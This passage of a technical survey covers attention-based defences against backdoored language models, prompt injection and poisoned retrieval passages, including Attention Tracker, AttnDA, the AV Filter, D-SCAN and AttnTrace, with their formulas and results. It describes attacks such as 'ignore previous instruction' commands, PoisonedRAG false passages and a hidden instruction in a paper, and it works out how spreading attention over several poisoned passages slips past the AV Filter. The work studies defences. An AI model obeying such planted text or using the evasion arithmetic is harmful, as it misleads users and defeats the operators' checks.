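Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that activates when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers tested the first step of the Microsoft method on it by letting the model write freely 512 times. Only one output was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and that question would not have activated it. The test did not measure attention in the presence of such a trigger, but a scanner that finds no candidate strings cannot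 go on to measure their attention.

*MetaBackdoor*, by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, describes an attack whose trigger is the position of tokens in the input, so there is no added word for any head to attend to. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and they mention earlier work on triggers that vary with the context. Neither their experiments nor Lyu's cover the sentence structures that Hidden Killer uses as triggers. There is therefore good evidence that attention reveals triggers made of characters, words or short phrases, but little evidence for other kinds.

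### Attention Tracker

Research on injected instructions has produced a simpler detector, which examines a single prompt and needs no backdoored model. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) examines attention from the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins to answer. In an ordinary prompt, some heads direct much of that token's attention to the instruction. When the data contains a planted command, those heads shift their attention to the command, which the paper calls the *distraction effect*. In one example, the model is asked to correct the grammar of a text that contains a command to ignore its instructions and decide whether a message is spam.

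Only some heads behave this way, so the method begins by finding them. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and paired them with the instruction to say a random word. For the attack version, they added a command to each sentence to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. For each head they then measured the total attention from the last token to the original instruction, with and without the attack. They kept a head if

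$$(\mu_N-k\sigma_N)-(\mu_A+k\sigma_A)>0$$

where $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation for normal prompts, $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the same for attacked prompts, and $k$ is 4. Suppose a head gives the instruction 60% of its attention on average in normal prompts and 20% in attacked ones. With standard deviations of 3 and 4 percentage points, the left side is 48 minus 36, so the head qualifies. If both standard deviations were 8 points, the left side would be negative and the head would drop out, even though its average shift is just as large. The rule favours heads that react consistently.

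It is a very strict rule. In Llama 3 it kept about 0.3% of the heads, which is around three in a model with 1,024. For a new prompt, the detector averages the attention to the instruction over the selected heads $H$:

$$FS=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(l,h)\in H}\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(I)$$

The *focus score* $\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(I)$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the tokens of the original instruction $I$. If the score falls below a threshold, the detector reports an injection. Because the score measures only attention to the original instruction, the detector does not need to locate the planted command, and the command's length has little effect. This makes the detector better suited to long commands than a search for one over-attended token.

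Hung and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attention Tracker scored 0.99 or 1.00 on a benchmark that combines five tasks with four styles of attack, and between 0.97 and 0.99 on a separate collection of injections from the company deepset. Its performance depended heavily on choosing the right heads. On the deepset collection, Llama 3 scored 0.986 with the selected heads and 0.821 with all of them. The gap gives a rough idea of how much performance Choudhary and colleagues may lose by averaging over all heads.

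Hung and colleagues selected the attention heads using one crudely worded attack, but the heads also worked on other kinds, so the method doesn't depend on the phrase "ignore previous instruction". They also compared attack styles and found that the more successful ones drew more attention away from the instruction. This was an early sign that the score reflects more what the model is about to do than what the planted text looks like.

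### Attention Tracker in agents

Hung and colleagues tested short, self-contained prompts. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools. The planted command is somewhere in the long, structured data a tool returns. With attention heads selected on synthetic data, as in the original method, AUROC averaged 0.57 over five models, barely better than guessing. The focus scores of attacked and harmless inputs largely overlapped.

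AttnDA, which replaces the original method, uses every head instead of a chosen few. Each head gets a weight equal to the difference between its mean focus scores with and without an attack, divided by the sum of the two variances (plus a small correction for stability). A head whose attention to the instruction rises during an attack can then count as evidence too, whereas the original method discards it. The table gives average AUROC over the five models.

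| Test set | Attention Tracker, synthetic training data | AttnDA, synthetic training data | Attention Tracker, training data from the same benchmark | AttnDA, training data from the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (tool results) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

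AttnDA is the strongest successor on AgentDojo, but it needs training examples from the setting where it will be used. Trained on synthetic data instead, it scored 0.62 on AgentDojo, and on short prompts it did worse than the method it was meant to improve. Its 0.94 on AgentDojo is also uncertain because GPU memory limited the experiment to 51 samples in total. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, sponsored the work.

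The learned weights help explain the failure. For Qwen2, almost every useful head on the deepset collection attended less to the instruction during an attack, as Hung and colleagues had assumed. On AgentDojo, about 42% of the heads attended more to it. The weights learned on AgentDojo were also almost entirely unlike those from the other collections, which suggests that different heads are involved, rather than the same heads with more noise.

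*Heads of Security* (2026) adds learned controls on attention to help models resist injections. It reports that most heads then attend less to untrusted content, while a minority attend more. The researchers think this minority helps the model detect injections. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of false memories planted in AI agents, finds that the depth of the most revealing heads varies widely between models. The best head was in the first layer of one Qwen model and the fourteenth layer of a small Gemma model, so a defender can't reuse one model's list of heads for another.

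Kawasaki and Lee say they don't know whether their results carry over to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG prompt with ten passages is probably closer in length to a tool result than to a one-sentence prompt, which is a reason to doubt that Attention Tracker's original scores would hold for RAG.

### Obeyed and ignored instructions

If the distraction effect comes from the wording of a planted command, it should appear whether or not the model obeys. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested this on two recent models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They gave each model 2,000 prompts containing an injection and had another language model judge whether each response followed the planted instruction. They then compared both the successful and the failed attacks with the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

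Attention Tracker was much better at detecting successful attacks than failed ones. Its AUROC was 0.949 for successful attacks and 0.691 for failed ones on Qwen, and 0.887 and 0.636 on Gemma. PIShield, which learns to recognise injected prompts from the model's hidden vector at the last token, showed the opposite tendency, scoring 0.637 for successful attacks on Qwen and 0.898 for failed ones. A model's internal state can evidently contain a clear sign of an injection even when the model's attention hasn't shifted to the injection.

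This is the best available evidence that Attention Tracker's signal depends more on the model's behaviour than on the form of the text, though the experiment wasn't clean. The successful and failed attacks were different texts, and the researchers had rewritten some of the failed ones until they worked, so the two groups may also differ in wording. Detection of failed attacks was still better than chance, so the mere presence of a command has some effect on attention. Both researchers work for Operant AI, a security company, but the method that did best on successful attacks was not their own.

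Newer detectors have begun to check separately whether an injection is present and whether the model follows it. *BASIS* (2026) measures how the instruction and the data compete for attention in each head, and trains a separate classifier for each check. To protect a single answer, a RAG operator may only need to catch the injected commands that the model is about to follow. Cleaning up a document collection also requires finding the commands that this model ignored, because another model might follow them.

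A poisoned passage that only states a false answer, such as a business story about Tim Cook joining OpenAI, doesn't replace the user's question with another task. The model still follows the original instruction but gets the answer wrong, so there is little reason to expect its attention to shift away from that instruction. To catch such a passage, a detector would instead have to measure how the model divides its attention among the passages.

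## Detecting poisoned passages by their share of attention

The Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter) compares how much attention the model gives each retrieved passage, instead of measuring attention to the user's instruction. Choudhary and colleagues, who presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that if nine passages support one answer and a single planted passage gets the model to give another, the planted one must have influenced the answer more than the others did. They estimate this influence from attention, which takes little compute, but they don't claim that attention measures cause and effect. When attention is spread too unevenly across the passages, the filter removes the one with the largest share.

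### Scoring each passage

The calculation begins with the averaged attention matrix $A$, which has answer tokens in its rows and prompt tokens in its columns. For each passage $z_t$, the filter finds the $\alpha$ tokens that the answer attends to most and adds up their weights over all $l$ answer tokens:

$$\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_t,A)=\sum_{i=1}^{l}\;\sum_{x_j\in \mathrm{Top}_\alpha(z_t)}A[i,j]$$

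Choudhary and colleagues try $\alpha=5$, $\alpha=10$ and $\alpha=\infty$, which counts every token. The smaller values count only the top few tokens because a handful, which earlier research calls *heavy hitters*, receive most of the attention when a model writes. Adding up the attention on every token would also favour long passages. Ideally, $\alpha$ would equal the number of heavy hitters in the poisoned passage, but that number depends on the length of the attacker's answer, which the defender doesn't know.

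The filter then divides each passage's score by the total for all $k$ passages. The result, as a percentage, is the Normalized Passage Attention Score (NPAS):

$$\mathrm{NPAS}(z_t)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_t,A)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{Score}_\alpha(z_i,A)}$$

If one passage scores 0.60 and nine others score 0.15 each, the total is 1.95, so the NPAS is 30.8% for the first and 7.7% for each of the others. The total excludes attention to the question and the system's instructions, so a passage can have a high NPAS even when little of the answer's attention goes to the retrieved text as a whole.

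When all ten passages are benign, each scores close to 10%, although passages near the end of the prompt score slightly higher. This *recency effect* comes from their position rather than their content.

### The removal loop

The filter needs two settings, a variance threshold $\delta$ and a removal budget $\epsilon$, which is the largest corruption fraction the defender wants to guard against. It works as follows:

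1. Run the model on all $k$ passages and sort them by attention score, to reduce the recency effect.
2. Run the model on the sorted passages and compute each one's NPAS and the variance of these scores.
3. If the variance is at most $\delta$, stop.
4. Otherwise, remove the passage with the highest NPAS and return to step 2, unless the removal budget is spent.

The model then answers from the remaining passages. In the main experiments, $k$ was 10 and $\epsilon$ was 0.1, so the filter could remove at most one passage. The loop therefore either dropped the most attended passage or kept all ten.

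Choudhary and colleagues say that using attention requires no extra runs of the model, since the model computes it anyway. But the algorithm as printed can take three runs per question in this setting: one to sort the passages, one to score them and one to answer from the nine that remain. That still takes less computation than Certified Robust RAG, the main defence they compare it with, which has the model answer separately from each passage and then combines the answers.

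To set the threshold, they measured the variance in benign retrieved sets for RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about recent news, with Llama 2 as the model. The mean plus one standard deviation was 26.2. They used this value for every model, question set and choice of $\alpha$, accepting some false alarms to miss fewer poisoned passages.

### What a variance of 26.2 means

The paper doesn't translate the threshold into a share of attention, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose one of ten passages has an NPAS of $s$ and the other nine split the rest equally. The mean is 10, the first passage is $s-10$ above it, and each of the others is $(s-10)/9$ below it. The variance is then

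$$\frac{1}{10}\left[(s-10)^2+9\left(\frac{s-10}{9}\right)^2\right]=\frac{(s-10)^2}{9}$$

This variance exceeds 26.2 when $s$ is above about 25.4%, or roughly two and a half times an equal share. The paper writes only "Var" and doesn't specify whether to divide by the number of passages, as here, or by one less. Dividing by nine instead of ten would lower the required $s$ only slightly, to about 24.6%.

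Choudhary and colleagues also tried thresholds from 10 to 40 and found that attack success changed little. In the same example, a threshold of 10 corresponds to a 19.5% share of attention, and a threshold of 40 corresponds to 29%. Their result would make sense if most successful poisoned passages received more than 29% of the attention.

An attacker can spread the attention across several poisoned passages. If $m$ of the ten passages each receive $s\%$ and the others share the rest equally, the variance is $\frac{m}{10-m}(s-10)^2$. Two poisoned passages would reach the filter's threshold at about 20% each, or 40% together, while four would need about 16% each, or 65% together. The more passages an attacker plants, the more total attention they can receive without crossing the threshold. When Choudhary and colleagues planted four PoisonedRAG passages among ten, the attack succeeded about 33%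 of the time despite the filter.

The variance can also rise without any passage standing out. Suppose three irrelevant passages get 2% of the attention each and seven useful ones share the rest equally, at 13.4% each. The variance is then 27.4, so the filter would remove a useful passage.

The share of attention needed to cross the threshold also depends on the number of passages. For $k$ passages with one outlier, the variance is $(s-100/k)^2/(k-1)$. With five passages, the outlier crosses 26.2 at a share of about 30%, only one and a half times the average, so a defender who retrieves five passages should set a new threshold. The removal budget matters because smaller differences in share can trigger another removal as the set shrinks. *InceptionRAG* (2026), which introduces a new poisoning attack and tests it against the AV Filter and four other defences, describes the loop as continuing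 until the variance falls below the threshold and mentions no budget. Without one, the loop could discard benign passages.

### The distinguishability game

Choudhary and colleagues define stealth with a game of the kind cryptographers use. A referee picks a question and retrieves a benign set of passages. An attacker who knows the whole system then adds poisoned passages to the collection, up to the allowed fraction of the retrieved set, and the referee retrieves again. The defender receives both sets in random order and has to say which is corrupted. The defender's *advantage* is

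$$\left|\Pr[\text{defender wins}]-\tfrac12\right|$$

An attack is $\tau$-stealthy if no defender with a realistic amount of computing time has an advantage above $\tau$. For a perfectly stealthy attack, $\tau$ is zero, so no such defender does better than guessing. One good defender shows that an attack isn't stealthy, but a defender's failure to beat guessing is only weak evidence that the attack is stealthy, since another defender might still succeed.

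The paper's defender computes the NPAS variance of both sets and labels the set with the higher variance as corrupted. It was right 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

This figure overstates how well a deployed filter would perform, for two reasons. First, the test counts only attacks that had already succeeded against the undefended system, where the poisoned passage presumably had the most influence. Second, the defender sees the benign and corrupted sets for the same question side by side, while a deployed filter receives only one set and has to compare it with a fixed threshold.

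The 78% covers two attacks on four models, and the individual rates vary widely. The published rates average about 84% for injected instructions and 73% for PoisonedRAG. By question set, they average about 84% on both versions of RealtimeQA but only 68% on Natural Questions. The lowest rate is 41%, for PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 and $\alpha=5$. That attack succeeded on only about 11 of every 100 questions, so the 41% is based on few cases.

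### How well the filter stops attacks

The experiments use 100 questions from each of four sets: RealtimeQA, a multiple-choice version of it, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from several documents. The passages come from Google Search or Wikipedia. Four of the five attacks plant false content, and the fifth an instruction. Choudhary and colleagues usually placed one poisoned passage at a random position among ten. They added it directly to the retrieved set, so the experiments don't test whether a search engine would return it.

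The table gives attack success rates on RealtimeQA. The ranges cover the three values of $\alpha$.

| Model | Injected instruction, no defence | With AV Filter | PoisonedRAG, no defence | With AV Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 26.6% | 2.4–2.8% | 23.4% | 7.4–8.6% |
| Llama 2 | 88.2% | 1.6–5.0% | 17.2% | 6.6–8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 14.0% | 2.6–3.0% | 29.4% | 6.2–7.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B distilled version) | 49.6% | 10.3–25.6% | 17.0% | 8.6–20.3% |
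| GPT-4o | 33.4% | 4.8–7.0% | 26.6% | 9.2–11.0% |

The filter had its largest effect on Llama 2 under prompt injection. Without a defence, the model answered correctly 5.8% of the time. The filter raised the model's accuracy to 60–62%, about the same as when there was no attack.

The filter was much weaker on DeepSeek-R1. With $\alpha=5$, injected instructions still worked about a quarter of the time, and PoisonedRAG succeeded slightly more often with the filter than without it. On Natural Questions, injections succeeded 19% to 29% of the time, down from 33%. In the distinguishability game, however, the same model's attention variance identified 75% to 89% of the successful injections on RealtimeQA. Poisoning evidently raises the variance in this model, so the fixed threshold, which came from Llama 2, may be the problem. The most attended passage may also have often been a benign one. Choudhary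 and colleagues report how often the filter removed the poisoned passage only for Mistral and Llama 2, where it did so in an average of 86% of the attacks that had succeeded without the filter (94% for injections and 78% for PoisonedRAG).

The defence still worked for GPT-4o when Mistral-7B supplied the attention scores, which suggests that the two models respond to many of the same planted words. But GPT-4o lost the most accuracy on clean questions, an average of 6.5 percentage points. Perhaps Mistral sometimes attended most to a passage that GPT-4o needed. None of the five models is close to the current frontier, so it is unclear how well a small open model can stand in for the newest closed ones.

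Over all models, accuracy without an attack fell by 4% to 6% on average, but the drop depended heavily on $\alpha$. When Mistral answered Natural Questions from Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell from 59% to 43% with $\alpha=5$, which counts only the top five tokens, and didn't fall at all with $\alpha=\infty$, which counts every token. However, counting every token let 27% of injections succeed, compared with 11% for the top five. An operator would have to choose between keeping accuracy and blocking more injections, and the average drop doesn't show this tradeoff.

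False alarms are more common than the loss of accuracy suggests. When it counted all tokens, the filter removed a passage from 24% of benign sets on average. The rate ranged from 9% for Llama 2 on the multiple-choice questions to 36% for both tested models on Natural Questions. These removals often did no harm because other passages supported the same answer. But a removal is weak evidence of an attack and doesn't by itself justify deleting documents from the collection.

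Across 30 settings, attacks succeeded an average of 5.8% of the time against the AV Filter and 4.0% against the keyword version of Certified Robust RAG. However, the AV Filter gave more correct answers under attack in 17 of those settings. Using both methods together reduced the average attack success rate to 1.2%.

### Other features that make poisoned passages easy to find

The PoisonedRAG passages in these experiments averaged between 369 and 391 characters, about twice the length of the benign ones. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the text inside each passage to make the attack stronger. They present the passage lengths as evidence that the filter doesn't rely on length. The evidence is convincing for injected instructions, which were about as long as benign passages or shorter, but less so for PoisonedRAG.

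Suppose every token in ten passages gets the same attention and one passage is twice as long as the others. If the filter counts all tokens, the longer passage has an NPAS of two elevenths, or 18%. That is below the threshold, but about halfway to it from the 10% the passage would have if all ten were the same length. The data are consistent with length helping the filter somewhat. For Llama 2 on the multiple-choice questions, the filter removed the PoisonedRAG passage in 77% of cases when it counted every token, but in only 47% when it counted the top five.

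Copying the user's question into a planted passage can also make the passage easy to find. For comparison, Choudhary and colleagues used a separate model to rank the passages by relevance and removed the top one. This matched or beat the AV Filter in most tests with injected instructions, because the injected passage contains the question word for word. The AV Filter did better in six of nine settings against PoisonedRAG and in all nine against RAG Paradox, another attack that plants false content.

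*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) finds the same kind of shortcut across the field. Of 21 published evaluations of RAG defences, at least eight used PoisonedRAG passages with the question pasted in front, five used a length cue instead, and twelve gave no false-positive rate for the setting they would deploy. When the researchers removed the pasted question from otherwise unchanged passages, the retriever still returned 93% of them, but the share missed by RAGuard, a content filter, rose from 19% to 76%. RAGuard analyses text rather than attention weights, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the AV Filter, but it shows how much a detector's score can depend on how researchers build their test passages.

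### Why a planted answer attracts attention

One test question is how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família are complete. The correct answer is five, but the attacker wants the model to answer three. The poisoned passage is written in the style of an encyclopedia and describes the cathedral as having completed "3 of its 6 planned central towers". Llama 2 answers "3".

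Choudhary and colleagues found that single tokens in the planted passage, including "3" and "6", each received more attention during this answer than many entire benign passages. Across the successful attacks they measured on Mistral and Llama 2, the most attended token in a poisoned passage had 2.6 to 6 times the attention weight of the most attended token in a benign passage.

Their explanation is that the model produces the attacker's answer by drawing on tokens that state or strongly imply it, and when the context contains few poisoned passages, those tokens are concentrated in one or two places. This applies to both false statements and injected instructions, since a command to output "3" also contains the answer. The filter therefore works without recognising commands or checking whether claims are true.

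This claim is more specific than saying that poisoned text looks strange to a model, because it predicts that even a fluent false passage will stand out if it contains the answer the model gives. Results for three other false-content attacks support that prediction. The filter reduced their average success rate on the multiple-choice questions from 37.1% to 9.7%, even though the passages often look natural to a person. By the same reasoning, a benign passage would also stand out if it were the only one with the correct answer, so the method assumes that at least two benign passages support that answer.

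### D-SCAN

D-SCAN, which Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Context Bites*, uses a trained classifier instead of a fixed variance threshold. It divides the attention a document receives by the document's length to get a *document attention density*. For document $D_k$ with $L_k$ tokens and an answer of $T$ tokens, this is

$$\rho_k=\frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{j\in D_k}\left(a_{1j}+a_{2j}+\cdots+a_{Tj}\right)$$

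where $a_{tj}$ is the attention weight from answer token $t$ to document token $j$. Dividing each density by the sum over all $K$ documents gives shares $\hat w_k$ that add up to one. D-SCAN then computes their entropy:

$$H_{\mathrm{doc}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat w_k\log\hat w_k$$

Entropy is highest when all documents receive equal shares of attention and zero when one document receives all of it. With five equal shares, it is 1.61, using natural logarithms. If two poisoned documents receive 35% each and three benign ones receive 10% each, it falls to 1.43. Ren and colleagues found lower entropy in poisoned cases and call the effect *attention collapse*, a strong term for a drop that can be moderate, as in this example.

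Entropy and variance are closely related. When the shares are fairly even,

$$H_{\mathrm{doc}}\approx\log K-\frac{K^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat w)$$

so a rise in variance means a fall in entropy, and replacing one measure with the other adds little information. In the five-document example, the formula predicts a fall of 0.19 and the actual fall is 0.18.

The two methods differ more in what they measure and how they use the result. The AV Filter adds up the attention on the most heavily attended tokens, while D-SCAN averages attention over the whole document, so a single heavily attended word would count for less in a long document than in a short one. D-SCAN also gives its linear classifier the entropy, variance and density of attention for both tokens and documents. The classifier labels the whole generation as attacked or clean, whereas the AV Filter removes a passage and lets the model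 answer again. Ren and colleagues say that D-SCAN can also locate the document behind the collapse, but their main scores measure only whether it recognises an attacked generation.

They tested it on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three sets of questions that require several documents to answer. Each clean case had five documents retrieved from Wikipedia. To make the poisoned version, they replaced two of the five with PoisonedRAG documents, a much larger share than the one in ten in the AV Filter's main tests. Half the test cases were poisoned. They generated ten answers per case for the main results and also measured performance with a single answer. The table compares the AUROC scores from both settings with those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model that was asked to judge whether the material was poisoned.

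| Question set | D-SCAN, ten answers | D-SCAN, one answer | Qwen2.5-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MuSiQue | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

D-SCAN had the best score on every set and clearly beat most of the specialised detectors. But its lead over Qwen2.5-7B was small when D-SCAN used only one answer. Even the ten-answer version led by less than two percentage points on the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms. Direct judgement is still an unreliable alternative, since a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B did much worse.

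Ren and colleagues argue that the spread of attention across documents is the dominant signal. On 2WikiMultihopQA, AUROC fell to 0.81 when they removed the document-level features and to 0.86 when they removed the token-level ones. The two results differed by less than 0.01 on MuSiQue, and on HotpotQA removing the token-level features lowered AUROC more. Both kinds of feature help, but the evidence that the document level dominates comes mainly from 2WikiMultihopQA.

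The detector remained effective when the poisoned documents failed to change the answer, although it did better when they succeeded. This qualifies the explanation based on matching words, because two planted documents seem to draw some attention even when the model rejects their claim, perhaps because both still contain the attacker's answer. The AV Filter's detection rates cover only successful attacks, so they can't be used to test this.

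D-SCAN's classifier was trained and tested on PoisonedRAG documents, so the results don't show how well it would detect a different attack. The test questions also favour the method because their answers combine facts from several documents, which should spread attention when the documents are clean. A simple question may have its answer in only one document, and attention could then concentrate on that document even if it is clean. The AV Filter's high false-alarm rate on Natural Questions, which mostly have short factual answers, is a reason to test for this.

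### Tracing a known bad answer

Attention can also help an operator find which documents caused a bad answer, after a user's complaint or a fact-checking system has flagged it. *TracLLM* (2025) calls this *context traceback*. Its own method runs the model on different parts of the context to see which texts make the bad output more likely, and can take minutes on a long context.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) does the same job with attention weights. It feeds the model the instruction, the context and the known bad answer, then scores each text by the average attention on its five most-attended tokens. This score resembles the AV Filter's, but the reason for using only a few tokens is slightly different. The researchers found that attention often concentrates on punctuation such as full stops, where the model may store a summary of the preceding sentence, and that the weights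 on other tokens are noisier.

Wang and colleagues also address the problem of attention being split among several poisoned texts. If $m$ tokens have identical key vectors in some head, none of them can receive more than $1/m$ of that head's attention, and they prove a more general bound for tokens that are merely similar. In an experiment that added more PoisonedRAG texts supporting the same answer while keeping the context length fixed, the highest weight on any poisoned token fell steadily.

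When several retrieved texts are poisoned, they split the model's attention, so each receives less. AttnTrace reduces this effect by scoring random subsets of the texts. If five of 50 texts are poisoned, a random subset of 20 contains two of them on average, and each of those two receives more attention than it would with all five present. The method repeats this 30 times and averages the scores.

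In tests with five PoisonedRAG texts per question and 50 texts retrieved, 89% to 96% of the five texts AttnTrace picked were poisoned, depending on the question set. Simple averaging of attention, without the subsets or the top-five rule, scored 75% to 87%. AttnTrace took 6 to 9 seconds per answer, compared with 96 to 144 for TracLLM. In a test with three poisoned texts per question and GPT-5 as the answering model, removing the texts AttnTrace picked cut attack success from 42% to 4%. The attention weights came from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, further evidence that a small open model can help analyse a closed one, at least when the defender already has the bad answer.

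Tracing is easier than filtering because it starts from an answer that someone has already judged to be bad. A filter has to determine whether anything is wrong before choosing what to remove, and its mistakes harm ordinary users. AttnTrace returns a fixed number of texts, five by default, and would do so even if the answer were good and none of the texts were poisoned. Its high precision therefore can't be compared with the AV Filter's 86% removal rate or used to estimate how many false alarms an attention-based filter would raise.

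Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a detector called TRACE in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. TRACE looks for influential keywords that recur across the retrieved documents, then checks whether those words affect the model's prediction. It can detect an attack and reveal the attacker's intended answer. Because it looks for repetition, it may work better when an attacker plants several passages with the same answer, which makes the AV Filter weaker.

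Wang and colleagues also used AttnTrace to shorten the input to ordinary detectors. They traced the three most influential texts in a long context and passed only those to Attention Tracker. This reduced the share of the simplest injections that Attention Tracker missed from 64% to 21%, in contexts that averaged over 11,000 words.

In a case study, GPT-4o-mini received a research paper of about 18,000 words containing a hidden instruction to write a favourable review. The model strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace divided the paper into 100-word segments and, in 36 seconds, ranked the one with the hidden instruction first.

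## Does attention show what influenced the answer?

A filter that removes the most attended passage relies on two inferences, either of which can be wrong. It treats heavy attention as a sign that the passage shaped the answer, and unusually strong influence as a sign that an attacker planted it.

### Attention, influence and origin

Influence is a matter of cause and effect, and researchers usually measure it by removal. They take a passage out of the context and check how much less likely the model becomes to give the same answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the standard *leave-one-out* score, which for passage $c_i$ is

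$$s_i=\log p(Y\mid C,q)-\log p(Y\mid C\setminus\{c_i\},q)$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $C$ is the retrieved set and $q$ is the question. If the model gives $Y$ with probability 0.9 when it has every passage and 0.3 without $c_i$, the score is about 1.10. If the probability only falls to 0.88, the score is 0.02. Neither this score nor an attention weight records a passage's origin, that is, whether an attacker planted it.

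Suppose a user asks when a museum closes, and only one of ten retrieved passages, taken from the museum's own page, gives the hours. The model will probably attend heavily to that passage, although no attacker wrote it. An outdated passage could make the answer wrong without any attack, and an attacker's passage with false hours might not affect the answer.

How much attention a passage gets can also differ from how much it influences the answer. If the museum's page and a travel guide both give the correct time, the model may attend to both, but removing either one would leave the answer unchanged. Even within a single head, a large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector. A token with a weight of 0.80 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08 to the output, while a token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length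 20 contributes 1.0, over twelve times as much.

### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention explains a model's predictions. They mostly used BiLSTMs, older networks that read a text in both directions, with one attention layer to combine the results. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction.

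For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention and by the effect of leaving each word out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average $\tau$ ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the dataset and the class. It was about 0.3 for IMDB film reviews. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings put about 65% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

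The agreement was much better, by about 0.375 on average, in a simpler network that processes each word separately. This is probably because a BiLSTM's vector for one word also contains information about its neighbours, so attention to a position isn't necessarily attention to the word there. Transformers have the same problem, because each layer mixes information between tokens before the next layer computes its weights. Wang and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they found attention concentrating on full stops.

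The second test used a negative film review that ends by calling the film a waste of time. The model attended mainly to "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of attention weights, concentrated on the word "was", that produced the same strongly negative score. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace warned researchers not to present highly attended words as responsible for a prediction.

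Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed the second test. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without changing the part of the model that computes them. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so it isn't surprising that some other set of weights gives the same result. A second possible explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

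Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran a stricter version, training whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the attention weights could not differ from the originals as much as in the earlier experiment. They then tested whether the new weights were as informative as the originals by using each set to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table gives F1 scores.

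| Task | Original weights | Equal weights | Weights trained to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.700 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.824 | 0.812 | 0.592 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.753 | 0.404 | 0.503 |
| Type of anemia in hospital records | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.932 |

On three of the four tasks, the original attention weights were clearly better than the alternatives trained to differ from them, so they must contain some information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception, the anemia task, to the data. They also found tasks that hardly need attention. On one set of news articles, a model forced to attend equally to every word scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for the normal model.

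Their conclusion depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. Attention may offer a *plausible* account, one that makes sense to a person, even if it isn't a *faithful* account of how the model reached its prediction. A poisoning filter needs at least a roughly faithful signal, because it uses attention weights to decide what to delete. The two papers disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest, since Wiegreffe and Pinter call the comparison with leave-one-out convincing. Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar position in *Is Attention Interpretable?* after manipulating the attention weights of trained text classifiers. They found that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator.

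The dispute over alternative attention weights matters less for a filter, because it reads the weights the model computed. An attacker can't replace those weights directly, but can change the text so that the model computes different ones.

### Attention and removal in newer models

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) compared attention with the effect of removing sources in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5-mini. They tested news summaries and three kinds of question answering, with 400 examples from each dataset. They judged each method by how much less likely the model's response became when they hid the five sources it ranked highest, and by how well its scores predicted the effect of hiding a random selection of sources.

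Plain averaging of attention over all heads and layers did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model answered a question about an American football game by listing three field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. The most useful heads attended to those three numbers in the match report, but the average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that also found averaging worked well for some models and badly for others.

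Their own method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. The score for source $s_i$, which can be a token or a sentence, is

$$\tau_i=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{\ell h}\,\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

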